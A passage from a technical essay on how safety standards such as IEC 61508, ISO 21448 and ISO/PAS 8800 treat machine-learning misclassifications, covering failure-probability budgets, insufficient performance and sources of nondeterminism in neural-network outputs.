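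Machine learning researchers choose a loss function, which assigns a penalty to every answer, and call the expected penalty over the operational profile the generalisation error. The simplest loss function is zero-one loss, which assigns 1 to any wrong answer and 0 to any right one. This penalty is *e*(*x*), so the generalisation error is the same sum. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats generalisation error under zero-one loss as equivalent to the pfd of IEC 61508.

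Equating the misclassification rate with a failure rate is useful because machine learning developers already try to reduce misclassifications, and safety engineers already know how to use failure rates. However, the equivalence depends on some conditions.

Using the overall error rate as the probability of failure on demand (pfd) assumes, among other things, that every input is a demand and every wrong answer is a dangerous failure. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors on a million images of train doorways, one for each departure. Someone is in the way in 20,000 of the images, and the detector gets 300 of these wrong. The other 700 errors are false alarms that only delay the train. The chance of a dangerous error is then 0.0003 per departure. But if a demand means a departure with someone in the doorway, the detector fails on 300 of 20,000 demands, so its pfd is 0.015, which is 15 times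 the overall error rate of 0.001.

Another condition is that each image has one right answer. In thick fog, the same pixels might come from an empty doorway or from one with a person in it. The detector would still give the same answer every time, but that answer would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, so *e*(*x*) would be a fraction. Zhao and colleagues use the term Bayes error for the errors that even the best possible classifier would make for this reason. This randomness is real, but it is in the relation between the image and the doorway, not in the model.

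The formula is also simpler than the pfd in IEC 61508. Zhao notes that the standard's pfd expresses the unavailability of a safety function, which may depend on time and the state of the equipment. The formula assumes a fixed configuration, a fresh start before each demand and an accurate way of deciding which answers are dangerous failures. Zhao presents it as an illustration of testing under operational conditions, not as a calculation that the standard prescribes.

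### A share of the failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose adding a failure probability for the AI to the sum that engineers already calculate for hardware. Braband works for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They reason that a hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box, so engineers can determine the required safety integrity level (SIL) in the same way whether or not the system contains AI. Engineers then allocate part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures to the AI.

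They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. It answers "right" whenever the measurement exceeds a threshold *z*. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and spread *σ*. The share of left objects that the classifier wrongly calls "right" is

*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If left objects average 10 with a spread of 1 and the threshold is 12, for example, *α* is about 2.3%.

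In practice the developers have to estimate *m* and *σ* from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. They write *γ* for the probability that the true value lies outside the interval, and add 2*γ* to the error because there are two estimates. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, so they divide the budget like this:

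| Item | Share of the pfd budget |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures | 0.05 |
| Classification error (*α*) | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty about the two estimates (2*γ*) | 0.025 |
| Total permitted at SIL 1 | 0.1 |

Braband and Schäbe justify the AI's share with a version of the strong claim. They say that learned parameters are random values, so the AI's later decisions will also be random. Their example doesn't depend on this, however. The rule is fixed once the developers set the threshold at 12, and *α* comes from the variation among the objects. The 2*γ* represents what the assessor doesn't know about those objects. An engineer who accepts only the weak claim could draw up the same budget.

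Braband and Schäbe also mention *λ*-AI, a measure Putzer proposed in 2019. Engineers usually write *λ* for a failure rate, and Braband and Schäbe describe *λ*-AI as similar to a hazard rate but complain that Putzer gives no concise definition. The pfd formula suggests that a definition would have to include the demand rate and the operational profile. The doorway detector's hourly error rate, about 0.04, is its pfd multiplied by the number of departures an hour. The railway's timetable sets the number of departures, and the pfd depends partly on what the detector's cameras see. A supplier who printed a *λ*-AI on the detector's data sheet would therefore also have to print the demand rate and operational profile it assumes.

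The left-right example is far simpler than an image classifier, because its designers know the exact shape of the distributions. Braband and Schäbe admit this, and challenge other researchers to construct a safety argument for a classifier that separates points on a plane when nobody knows the underlying model. They conclude that if no one can, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety-related applications. In the meantime, they suggest using AI only where errors have no critical consequences, or having a simpler conventional system check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

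### Safety cases built on a failure probability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Zhao and colleagues build one for neural networks around the claim that the probability of failure on demand is below a required value. They acknowledge that such numbers are controversial for conventional software, but think that arguments about machine learning are naturally stated in terms of probability.

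The argument begins with evidence from development, such as a proof that small changes to certain images don't alter the network's answer. An assessor might conclude from this that there is a 90% chance that the network's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴. The network then goes into operation or field testing, and each demand it handles correctly increases the assessor's confidence.

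Ordinary Bayesian statistics can do this updating, but the assessor must first assign a probability to every possible value of the pfd. Few assessors know that much, and the assumptions they add to fill the gaps can make the result dangerously optimistic. Zhao and colleagues instead use Conservative Bayesian Inference. The assessor states only the partial belief, and the method uses whichever complete set of probabilities consistent with that belief gives the worst result.

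Disciplined development still matters in this safety case. Zhao and colleagues think that developers of safety-critical networks should try to reduce every avoidable part of the generalisation error to zero. The number measures how strongly the evidence supports the belief that they have succeeded. The calculation assumes that demands are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they don't influence one another and all follow the same probability distribution. It also assumes that the operational profile stays constant. Zhao and colleagues list justifying both assumptions as an open problem.

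Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, make the clearest case for the weak claim in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). They accept that learned components fail systematically but still set a numerical target. They argue that IEC 61508 sets its targets for a whole safety function, and that systematic faults contribute to how often the function fails, even if engineers calculate only with the random ones. They say developers should prevent and remove as many faults as they can, then estimate how often the remaining ones will cause failures.

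They think this especially makes sense for learned components, because these components probably still contain faults and there are good techniques for estimating how often those faults show up. Once the programmer of the tank's controller has corrected the faulty line, there are no known failures left to count. The doorway detector's developers can find hundreds of misclassified images in testing, retrain it and still find hundreds, which they can count to estimate a failure rate.

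Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs for a car. It fails dangerously when it misses a sign without warning that it may be wrong, and the target is to keep the probability of this below 0.002. The test uses 100,000 images that all contain a stop sign, because an image without one can't produce this failure. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, but it might miss fewer by luck. To be 99.99% confident that the target has been met, they accept only a component that misses fewer than 149.

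The test images cover public streets in Germany, which is the component's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. If the car crosses into France, the test results no longer apply. Kläs and colleagues assume that this kind of thing accounts for 0.05% of uses and that the component fails every time. If *t* is its failure probability on German streets, the requirement becomes

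*t* × (1 − 0.0005) + 0.0005 ≤ 0.002,

so *t* can be at most about 0.0015. The 0.05% can't usually come from statistics alone, so the final number partly depends on the judgement of experts.

They also argue that developers must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even if the component already meets the target. This requirement answers the worry that a permitted failure rate lets developers leave known faults in place.

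### The same detector under different profiles

The weak claim holds only for a stated operational profile. A contributor to *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that a program that succeeds on at least one input and fails on at least one other can have any reliability from 0% to 100%, depending on how often each input occurs. The doorway detector's failure rate would range from 0% on a line that produced none of the 1,000 images it misclassifies to 100% on a line that produced only those images.

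Real profiles vary less than that, but still enough to matter. Littlewood observes that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that people who speak of a product's reliability mean its reliability in a particular environment. Zhao extends this to language models, where users may differ in what they ask and in what they count as a failure.

Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too. A relay wears out sooner if it is hot or switches more often, so dependence on conditions alone is no reason to deny classifiers a failure rate. A classifier's conditions are much harder to describe, though. An engineer can specify a relay's environment with a few quantities such as temperature and load, but nobody can write down the probability of every image that a camera might take. Littlewood and colleagues say the same of the demands on a reactor's protection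 system. Their model doesn't require anyone to know all these probabilities, because testers can estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd) from a sample of demands that represents real use.

The quality of the number therefore depends on the quality of that sample. Pai translates an aviation safety target into requirements for a sign detector in an aircraft braking system. He considers it a key requirement that developers carefully describe the input probabilities when they define the ODD.

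The reasoning also fails if someone chooses the inputs deliberately. A vandal who knew of an image that the detector misclassifies could hold a print of it in front of the camera at every departure. The detector's parameters and its usual profile would be unchanged, but the failure rate at the doorway would no longer be one in 1,000.

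## The case for a third category: insufficient performance

Both the systematic view and the quasi-random view treat a misclassification as a failure. Some car industry standards allow a different answer. A detector with sound hardware and correct code can do exactly what its developers built it to do and still not do it well enough to be safe. When it misclassifies an input, nothing has malfunctioned, because it was never able to classify that input correctly.

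This is the idea behind ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers functions that depend on the vehicle correctly perceiving its surroundings or its occupants, such as emergency braking and automated driving. It isn't meant for established functions with well-trusted test methods, such as airbags.

Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and deal with faults that make the vehicle depart from it. Suppose a carmaker designs a car to brake for every pedestrian its camera recognises. The engineers make sure that a short circuit or a programming mistake doesn't prevent the braking. ISO 21448 covers whether the camera recognises enough pedestrians.

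### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, the developers may have left an uncommon road sign out of it, so the car can't process the sign. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor with too short a range.

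Neither causes harm until a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a driving scenario, sets off a hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor perception.

ISO calls a single component's wrong output an output insufficiency. A misclassification is therefore an output insufficiency, while the lasting weakness that produced it is the functional insufficiency. The wording isn't entirely consistent, since the road sign example also lists "misclassification by algorithm" as a performance insufficiency.

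### From a gap in the training data to a late brake

Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking that relies on a camera and a static pedestrian detector.

1. The developers collect very few photographs of pedestrians with a low sun behind them.
2. The trained detector is poor at recognising dark silhouettes against a bright sky. This performance insufficiency is present in every car from the first day, and for months it may have no effect.
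3. One evening a car drives west at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps onto a crossing in front of the sun. This is the triggering condition.
4. The detector reports an empty road in one image after another. Each of these missed detections is an output insufficiency.
5. The pedestrian walks into the shadow of a building and the detector recognises them. The car brakes one second late, after travelling about 14 metres further than it should have. This is the hazardous behaviour.
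6. The car hits the pedestrian unless the driver has already braked or the pedestrian jumps clear.

An investigator examining the car afterwards would find no damaged chip or faulty code. The low sun occurs unpredictably but with some frequency, so an engineer who favours the quasi-random treatment would introduce a probability at the third step.

The gap in the data may also result from the specification. If nobody wrote down that the detector must work against a low sun, the developers had no reason to collect the photographs. UL, a safety testing company, gives a similar example in which an incomplete specification leaves a type of animal out of the training data. The triggering condition is the presence of that animal on the road.

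### Three kinds of error in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning but doesn't focus on it. In December 2024 the same committee published a document that does, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Its scope statement lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" side by side as sources of risk from AI.

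All three can leave the same pedestrian undetected, but developers deal with them using different methods:

| Kind of error | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware error | A particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the detector's parameters | ISO 26262, adapted for AI |
| Systematic error | A bug in the surrounding code swaps the red and blue values of every pixel | ISO 26262, adapted for AI |
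| Output insufficiency | The detector runs as built and misses a backlit pedestrian | ISO 21448, extended for AI |

The specification also covers some AI that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO considers the applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the specification focuses on helping developers build a safety argument for each project. ISO has listed ISO 21448 as due for revision since October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 since February 2026.

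### A stop sign detector that may miss one image in twenty

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) applies the specification to a detector that finds traffic signs in video. He considers only errors caused by functional insufficiencies and assumes that other engineers deal with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the detector.

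The car's safety engineers first decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many images of each sign the camera will capture, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how much distance it needs to stop. They use these figures to set a requirement that the detector find stop signs in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres. They also require it to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

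The developers turn these requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This measure accounts for missed signs, false detections and inaccurately located signs. The detector must reach this score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and objects partly hiding it.

Hawkins starts from about 52,000 images taken on German roads. The developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain, where the car will drive, and find too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones. In the final tests, the chosen detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. The developers now know that thicker haze is a triggering condition, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report such limits to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

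The work is not divided as neatly as the table shows. The limit on how many stop signs the car may miss comes from an analysis under ISO 26262, although the misses themselves are insufficiencies. As part of the work on insufficiencies, the developers also train the image labellers and check samples of their work, because a tired labeller can draw a box in the wrong place. A functional safety engineer would recognise this kind of human mistake during development as a typical cause of systematic failures.

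A detector can also meet the 95% requirement and still miss some stop signs entirely. Suppose the car passes 100 stop signs and captures 100 images of each. The requirement allows the detector to miss 500 of the 10,000 images. The car will stop every time if the detector misses five images of each sign, but it will drive through five junctions if the detector misses every image of five signs.

### Burton's causal model

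Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests requirements that deal with this problem. He requires a pedestrian detector to detect each pedestrian within the critical range often enough, and accurately enough, in any sequence of *N* images to avoid a collision, rather than to get a certain share of all images right. The developers choose *N* and the other limits for each application. An isolated miss is acceptable under this requirement, but a long run of misses isn't.

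Burton adapts a standard model from dependability research, in which a fault leads to an error and an error may lead to a failure. In his version, limitations in the training data or the design of the machine learning model cause insufficiencies. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose an insufficiency and produce an erroneous output. A failure occurs only if later processing doesn't compensate for that output, so that the system can act unsafely. For example, if the system stops detecting a pedestrian in the middle of the road, but a plausibility check detects the sudden disappearance and keeps the car braking, there has been an error but no failure.

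He writes the safety requirement as a contract. Whenever an input meets certain assumptions *A*, the system's output must satisfy a guarantee *G*. The guarantee may allow "bounded deviations" from the right answer on individual inputs. Since nobody can check every input, Burton turns the contract into a condition on probabilities:

P(*A* and *G*) / P(*A*) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantee. Suppose the developers assume daylight, and 80% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in daylight. If the system keeps its guarantee in daylight encounters that make up 79.96% of the total, the result is 0.7996/0.80 = 0.9995. The failure probability is the remaining 0.0005.

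Encounters at night don't count towards this result, so developers could improve the result by narrowing their assumptions without improving the detector. Burton therefore asks for a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation. If the guarantee is that the answer is right and the assumptions cover every demand, the failure probability equals the pfd in the quasi-random treatment.

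Burton doesn't think measuring the failure rate is enough. He also wants tests of specific weaknesses in the model, evidence of how many errors the safeguards catch in operation, and measures during design such as better criteria for choosing training data. For pedestrians missed because the model generalises poorly, he suggests a balanced training set and a comparison with data from another sensor.

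### A hazard with no integrity level

Treating insufficient performance as a separate category can affect which components engineers analyse at all. Under ISO 26262, engineers set the integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D, by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the car is exposed to the situation and how easily people can control it. If the combined rating is low enough, the component is labelled QM, for "quality management", and needs only the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures.

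Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that a QM component can still create serious hazards. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road, but it may mistake a similar road beside a motorway for the motorway itself. If the car then offers the feature and the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and collide with something.

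Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, rated this scenario under both standards:

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2: severe injuries, survival probable | S2 |
| Exposure | E2: low probability | Not part of this check |
| Controllability | C2: normally controllable | C2 |
| Result | QM, no special measures | Assess the remaining risk |

The results differ because a low exposure rating can reduce a hazard to QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, engineers must investigate further whenever severity and controllability are both rated above zero. A team that used only the ISO 26262 analysis could therefore overlook a misclassification that could cause severe injuries.

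This is an argument about analysis, not evidence of accidents. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk was too high, but didn't measure it. The requirements they derive also need more work. One requires the component to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires a new confidence score at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% limit allows 1,800 errors where the ten-hour limit allows one.

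### Whether an insufficiency is a systematic failure under a new name

One could object that the car industry has only renamed systematic failures. The failure to detect the pedestrian meets the IEC 61508 definition just as the doorway detector's errors do.

Some people who use the new vocabulary come close to agreeing. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), an early paper by engineers at Valeo and Volkswagen, defines the insufficiencies of neural networks as "systematic and latent weaknesses". When Hawkins summarises what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to ISO 26262, he speaks of "classic systematic faults", which suggests there may be another kind of systematic fault.

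ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says they need different measures, which complement those in ISO 26262. This is a good reason for a separate standard. Reviewing the braking code more carefully won't reveal that the training data lack backlit pedestrians, whereas a search for triggering conditions might. But two problems can need different remedies and still be of the same kind. A wrong calibration value in a manual and a missing connection in a circuit are both systematic faults, though engineers would look for them in different ways.

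A better reply is that a systematic failure must first be a failure, so the component must depart from what its developers required. The tank's controller violates its specification whenever it leaves the valve open at exactly 8 bar. The stop sign detector has to be right in 95% of images, so missing one image, or several, doesn't violate its requirement. ISO's definition of intended behaviour supports this, since a note allows for limits inherent in the technology.

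The reply works only for errors within the tolerance. If the detector finds signs in only 90% of images, it violates its specification. The shortfall has a cause in development and only a change can remove it, so by the reply's logic it is a systematic failure. But a carmaker would still call it a performance insufficiency and handle it under ISO 21448.

The reply also depends on a tolerance that people choose. A supplier could make a failing detector compliant by lowering its requirement from 95% to 90%, and the car would miss just as many signs. ISO 21448 partly guards against this, because it treats a requirement loose enough to contribute to hazardous behaviour as an insufficiency of specification. The carmaker would still have to address the hazard, even though the detector met its requirement.

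A misclassification can therefore be both a systematic failure and a functional insufficiency. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure by its cause and remedy, while ISO 21448 defines a functional insufficiency by its contribution to hazardous behaviour. In practice, carmakers use the second term where they find no fault of the kind that ISO 26262 covers. The objection is correct about the definitions, but the separate category still gives engineers a reason to look for hazards in equipment that works as built.

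### Numerical targets for insufficient performance

Even if misclassifications have their own category, developers must still say how many are acceptable. Under ISO 21448, they set an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO gives the example of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Developers then set validation targets, which they use to argue that the car meets the criterion. One such target is no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain number of hours.

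Burton reads the standard as requiring quantitative acceptance criteria. ISO's definition also allows qualitative ones, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. But for a detector that everyone expects to make some errors, it is hard to see how developers could do without numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative target of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. If the rate in testing were higher, they would tighten the requirements, for example by having the car hand back control when the component's confidence falls below 0.85 instead of 0.80.

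Like a pfd, these numbers depend on the operational profile. Nobody can describe that profile perfectly, so Burton regards any measured failure rate as only an approximation. His simplest measure divides the number of failures by the number of test inputs, which is accurate only if the tests reflect what the car will encounter.

Good tests for insufficiencies often don't reflect how frequently each condition occurs in service. Hawkins adds difficult images to the final test set, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, because they are more likely to expose weaknesses. This can greatly increase the measured failure rate. The train's doorway detector is wrong on 9% of backlit images and about 0.01% of the others, and in service one image in 100 is backlit. If its developers made half of the test images backlit, they would measure an error rate of about 4.5%, although the rate in service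 is 0.1%. They could correct for this by weighting the two groups, but only if they knew how often images are backlit in service.

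## Does the same input always produce the same error?

The examples so far have assumed that the doorway detector always gives the same answer to the same image. The systematic view depends on this, because an error that came and went with identical pixels would be hard to trace to a fixed cause. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the ISO/IEC technical report, notes that people often call AI outputs probabilistic "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". Chance could enter at five places on the way from the doorway to the answer:

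| Source of chance | What varies | Does it act on a static model in use? | Can it change the answer to identical pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of inputs | Which scene the camera faces next | Yes | No |
| Sensor noise | The pixel values that the camera records from one scene | Yes | No |
| Training run | Starting parameters and order of the training data | No, it ends when developers freeze the model | No |
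| Numerical variation | How the computer rounds its sums | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sampling of outputs | Random numbers that help to choose the answer | Only if the model samples | Yes |

The arrival of inputs is the basis of the quasi-random treatment and doesn't require any randomness in the model.

### Different answers to nearly identical images

Sensor noise also alters the image before it reaches the detector. The light entering a camera and the camera's electronics both fluctuate slightly, so two photographs of a motionless doorway differ in some pixel values. The noise is physically random, but a working camera produces it too, so it isn't a hardware failure. It supports the quasi-random treatment, because even someone who knew exactly what was in the doorway couldn't predict the exact pixel values.

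Small differences between images can change a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They turned off random sampling and shifted each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, with the pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. On average, a single shift changed between 4% and 8% of a model's answers. In five openly available models, between 11% and 24% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed the answer. The figure was 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which newer models have since replaced.

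In one example, a model's answer to whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies changed from yes to no when the picture was shifted by two pixels. The model's probability for "yes" varied widely between shifts rather than staying near 50%, so a developer couldn't catch every such case by flagging answers with probabilities near 50%. However, the models were far more likely to be right about pictures for which their answers never changed.

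An earlier paper, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), used real video instead of artificial shifts. It tested classifiers on 3,139 video frames from two datasets, with a median of 20 neighbouring frames each, taken from within about 0.3 seconds. People checked that the neighbours looked alike. On one dataset, one network classified 84.8% of the chosen frames correctly, but its score fell to 70.2% when a single wrong answer among the neighbours counted as a failure. In at least 14.6% of the scenes, the network was right about the chosen frame and wrong about a frame that looked almost the same. The 70.2% score is a worst-case measure, so it doesn't give the error rate on an ordinary frame.

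The frames differed in movement, lighting, video compression and noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much sensor noise contributes. Networks trained on images with added noise, blur or compression did no better. Their median drop on the same dataset was 15.6 percentage points, against 15.0 for networks without that training.

The problem persists in recent systems. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested a model that labels every pixel of a drone's video, for example as road or building. Between one sampled frame and the next, 30.25% of the pixels changed label. Correcting for the drone's movement reduced this to 26.24%.

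*Albireo* (2026) describes a video detection system that compensates for "detector flicker", in which the detector suddenly misses an object it had recently found with high confidence. The system then reports the object at its predicted position for at most two consecutive frames on which the detector runs, because the prediction becomes less reliable without a new detection.

If an engineer saves the frames a detector has processed and runs them through the same detector again, it will normally fail on the same ones. Its errors might still look random to someone watching it find a passenger, lose them and find them again.

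### Training the same model twice

Training involves chance, or at least computer-generated numbers that imitate it. Developers usually start a neural network from random parameters and show it the training examples in random order. This is why the two copies of ResNet-152 that Yan and colleagues compared could be equally accurate but disagree on individual images.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) examines the same effect in models that predict a patient's risk. In one experiment, researchers trained 100 versions of each type of model on the same 500 examples, changing only the random seed, and recorded the risk each version predicted for a simulated patient whose true risk was 38.1%. On both the simulated data and a real clinical dataset, the predictions of neural networks varied more than those of logistic regression, a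 simpler statistical method. A patient's predicted risk, and any decision based on it, can therefore depend on which trained version of a model the hospital installs.

The randomness in training ends before the model goes into service, though it is the best evidence for the claim that learned models are random by nature. According to the technical report, both systematic and random errors can occur during training. A random event in training can therefore leave a fault that stays in the product, much as a tired programmer's mistake does in conventional code.

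The comparison with hardware would be closer if the railway trained a separate detector for each train instead of installing one version on all of them. The detectors would then vary, as relays do because of manufacturing tolerances. A passenger's risk would depend partly on which train arrived, although each detector would still repeat its own errors.

### Rounding that depends on hardware and workload

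Identical pixels can lead to different answers if the computer rounds its sums differently. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,230 and four 4s:

- If it adds the 4s one at a time, the total stays at 1,230, because 1,234 rounds back down each time.
- If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 16, and the total of 1,246 rounds to 1,250.

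If this total is the detector's score for "clear" and its score for "blocked" is 1,240, the order of addition determines whether the train departs.

A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks, can multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a common explanation for why the same input can give different outputs is mostly wrong for language models. That explanation is that GPUs do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish.

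The article nevertheless reports varying answers from a Qwen language model. The experimenters gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it always choose the most probable next token (a word or fragment of a word). It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

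The texts differed because the number of requests the server processed together, called the batch size, varied. The server's software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. It would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but a user can't see what other people are asking. When the experimenters switched to software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

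In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the models always choosing the most probable token. When numbers were stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation was zero.

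The model's answers to the same question diverged where two tokens had similar probabilities. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token changes, the model bases the next tokens on different text, so a rounding difference can alter the rest of the answer.

A classifier gives a single answer, so rounding errors have less chance to build up. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) finds that ordinary compilation, the step that prepares a model to run efficiently on a particular chip, slightly changed the models' numbers but not their predictions. Object detectors may be more sensitive to small numerical changes because they also sort and filter the objects they find. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) finds that detectors' results agree less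 across different software than those of models that label every pixel, partly because of how the software orders results and breaks ties.

A classifier can give different answers for the same input when its computing setup changes. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a scan that a model labelled as an abdominal CT in the standard test setup and as a chest X-ray when it ran on two GPUs. They then searched for slightly altered images that the model classified correctly on one GPU and incorrectly on several. For models that handle only images, the search succeeded for 21% to 43% of the images, depending on the model and setup. Because the search looked for disagreements, these figures don't show how often ordinary images would cause one.

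Most of this variation fits the systematic view because it comes from the choice of hardware and software, and engineers can remove it by changing the design. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that gives bit-for-bit identical results, even on different types of GPU. The deviations are also regular enough that *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them as clues to which system produced an answer.

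The same machine sometimes gives different results for the same input. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that one neural-network operation, run 10,000 times with identical input, gave three different outputs on AMD hardware but was deterministic on NVIDIA hardware. The likely cause is variation in the order in which the chip schedules parallel work. Such variation is unpredictable, unlike a frozen model's errors, which normally repeat. But it does not fit neatly under the IEC definition of a random hardware failure, because nothing has degraded.

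A detector on a train can avoid most of these problems if it processes one image at a time on one type of processor. Its developers should test it with the hardware and software that the railway will install, because some of its answers may differ on another setup.

### Models that choose their answers partly at random

Some models are designed so that the same input can produce different outputs. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and developers often have it draw one at random in proportion to those probabilities instead of always taking the most probable. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

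An accuracy score based on one try per question can't show whether a model fails the same questions every time. Suppose one model always fails the same three questions out of 100, and another has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try. Both score 97% on a single try. If a model has to answer a question correctly four times in a row, the first still scores 97%, but the second scores only 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. If one success in four tries is enough, the first still scores 97% and the second scores almost 100%.

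*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to 18 models from leading AI companies. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
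| Right at least once in four tries, scored by family | 100% |
| Right consistently across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best models could evidently solve these problems, but not reliably. Some of the gap may not come from random sampling, because a model that always failed one variant in a family would also fail the consistency measure for that family. The scores also aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

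Sampling can also make training look more random than it is. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares sets of problems that appear difficult for models, based on 32 sampled attempts at each problem. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.751 between two models with different training seeds and 0.798 between two tests of the same model. Sampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that someone might have blamed on training.

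Of the five sources, sampling best supports the claim that a model can be random while it runs. With sampling, asking three times and taking the majority answer can remove some errors, which doesn't work with the doorway detector. But sampling is a design choice, and developers can switch it off. It also doesn't involve hardware degradation, so it gives no reason to call an ordinary classifier's misclassifications random hardware failures.

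### When the camera never takes the same picture twice

Pai calls a static model deterministic, which means only that identical inputs produce the same output, and a camera on a train will hardly ever record the same image twice. Passengers would more naturally call two situations the same if someone stands in the same place in the same sunlight, and the detector's answer can differ between them.

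Let *s* be a scene and *P*(*x* | *s*) the probability that the camera turns it into image *x*. As before, *e*(*x*) is 1 if the detector gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The chance of an error in that scene is

*q*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *s*) *e*(*x*).

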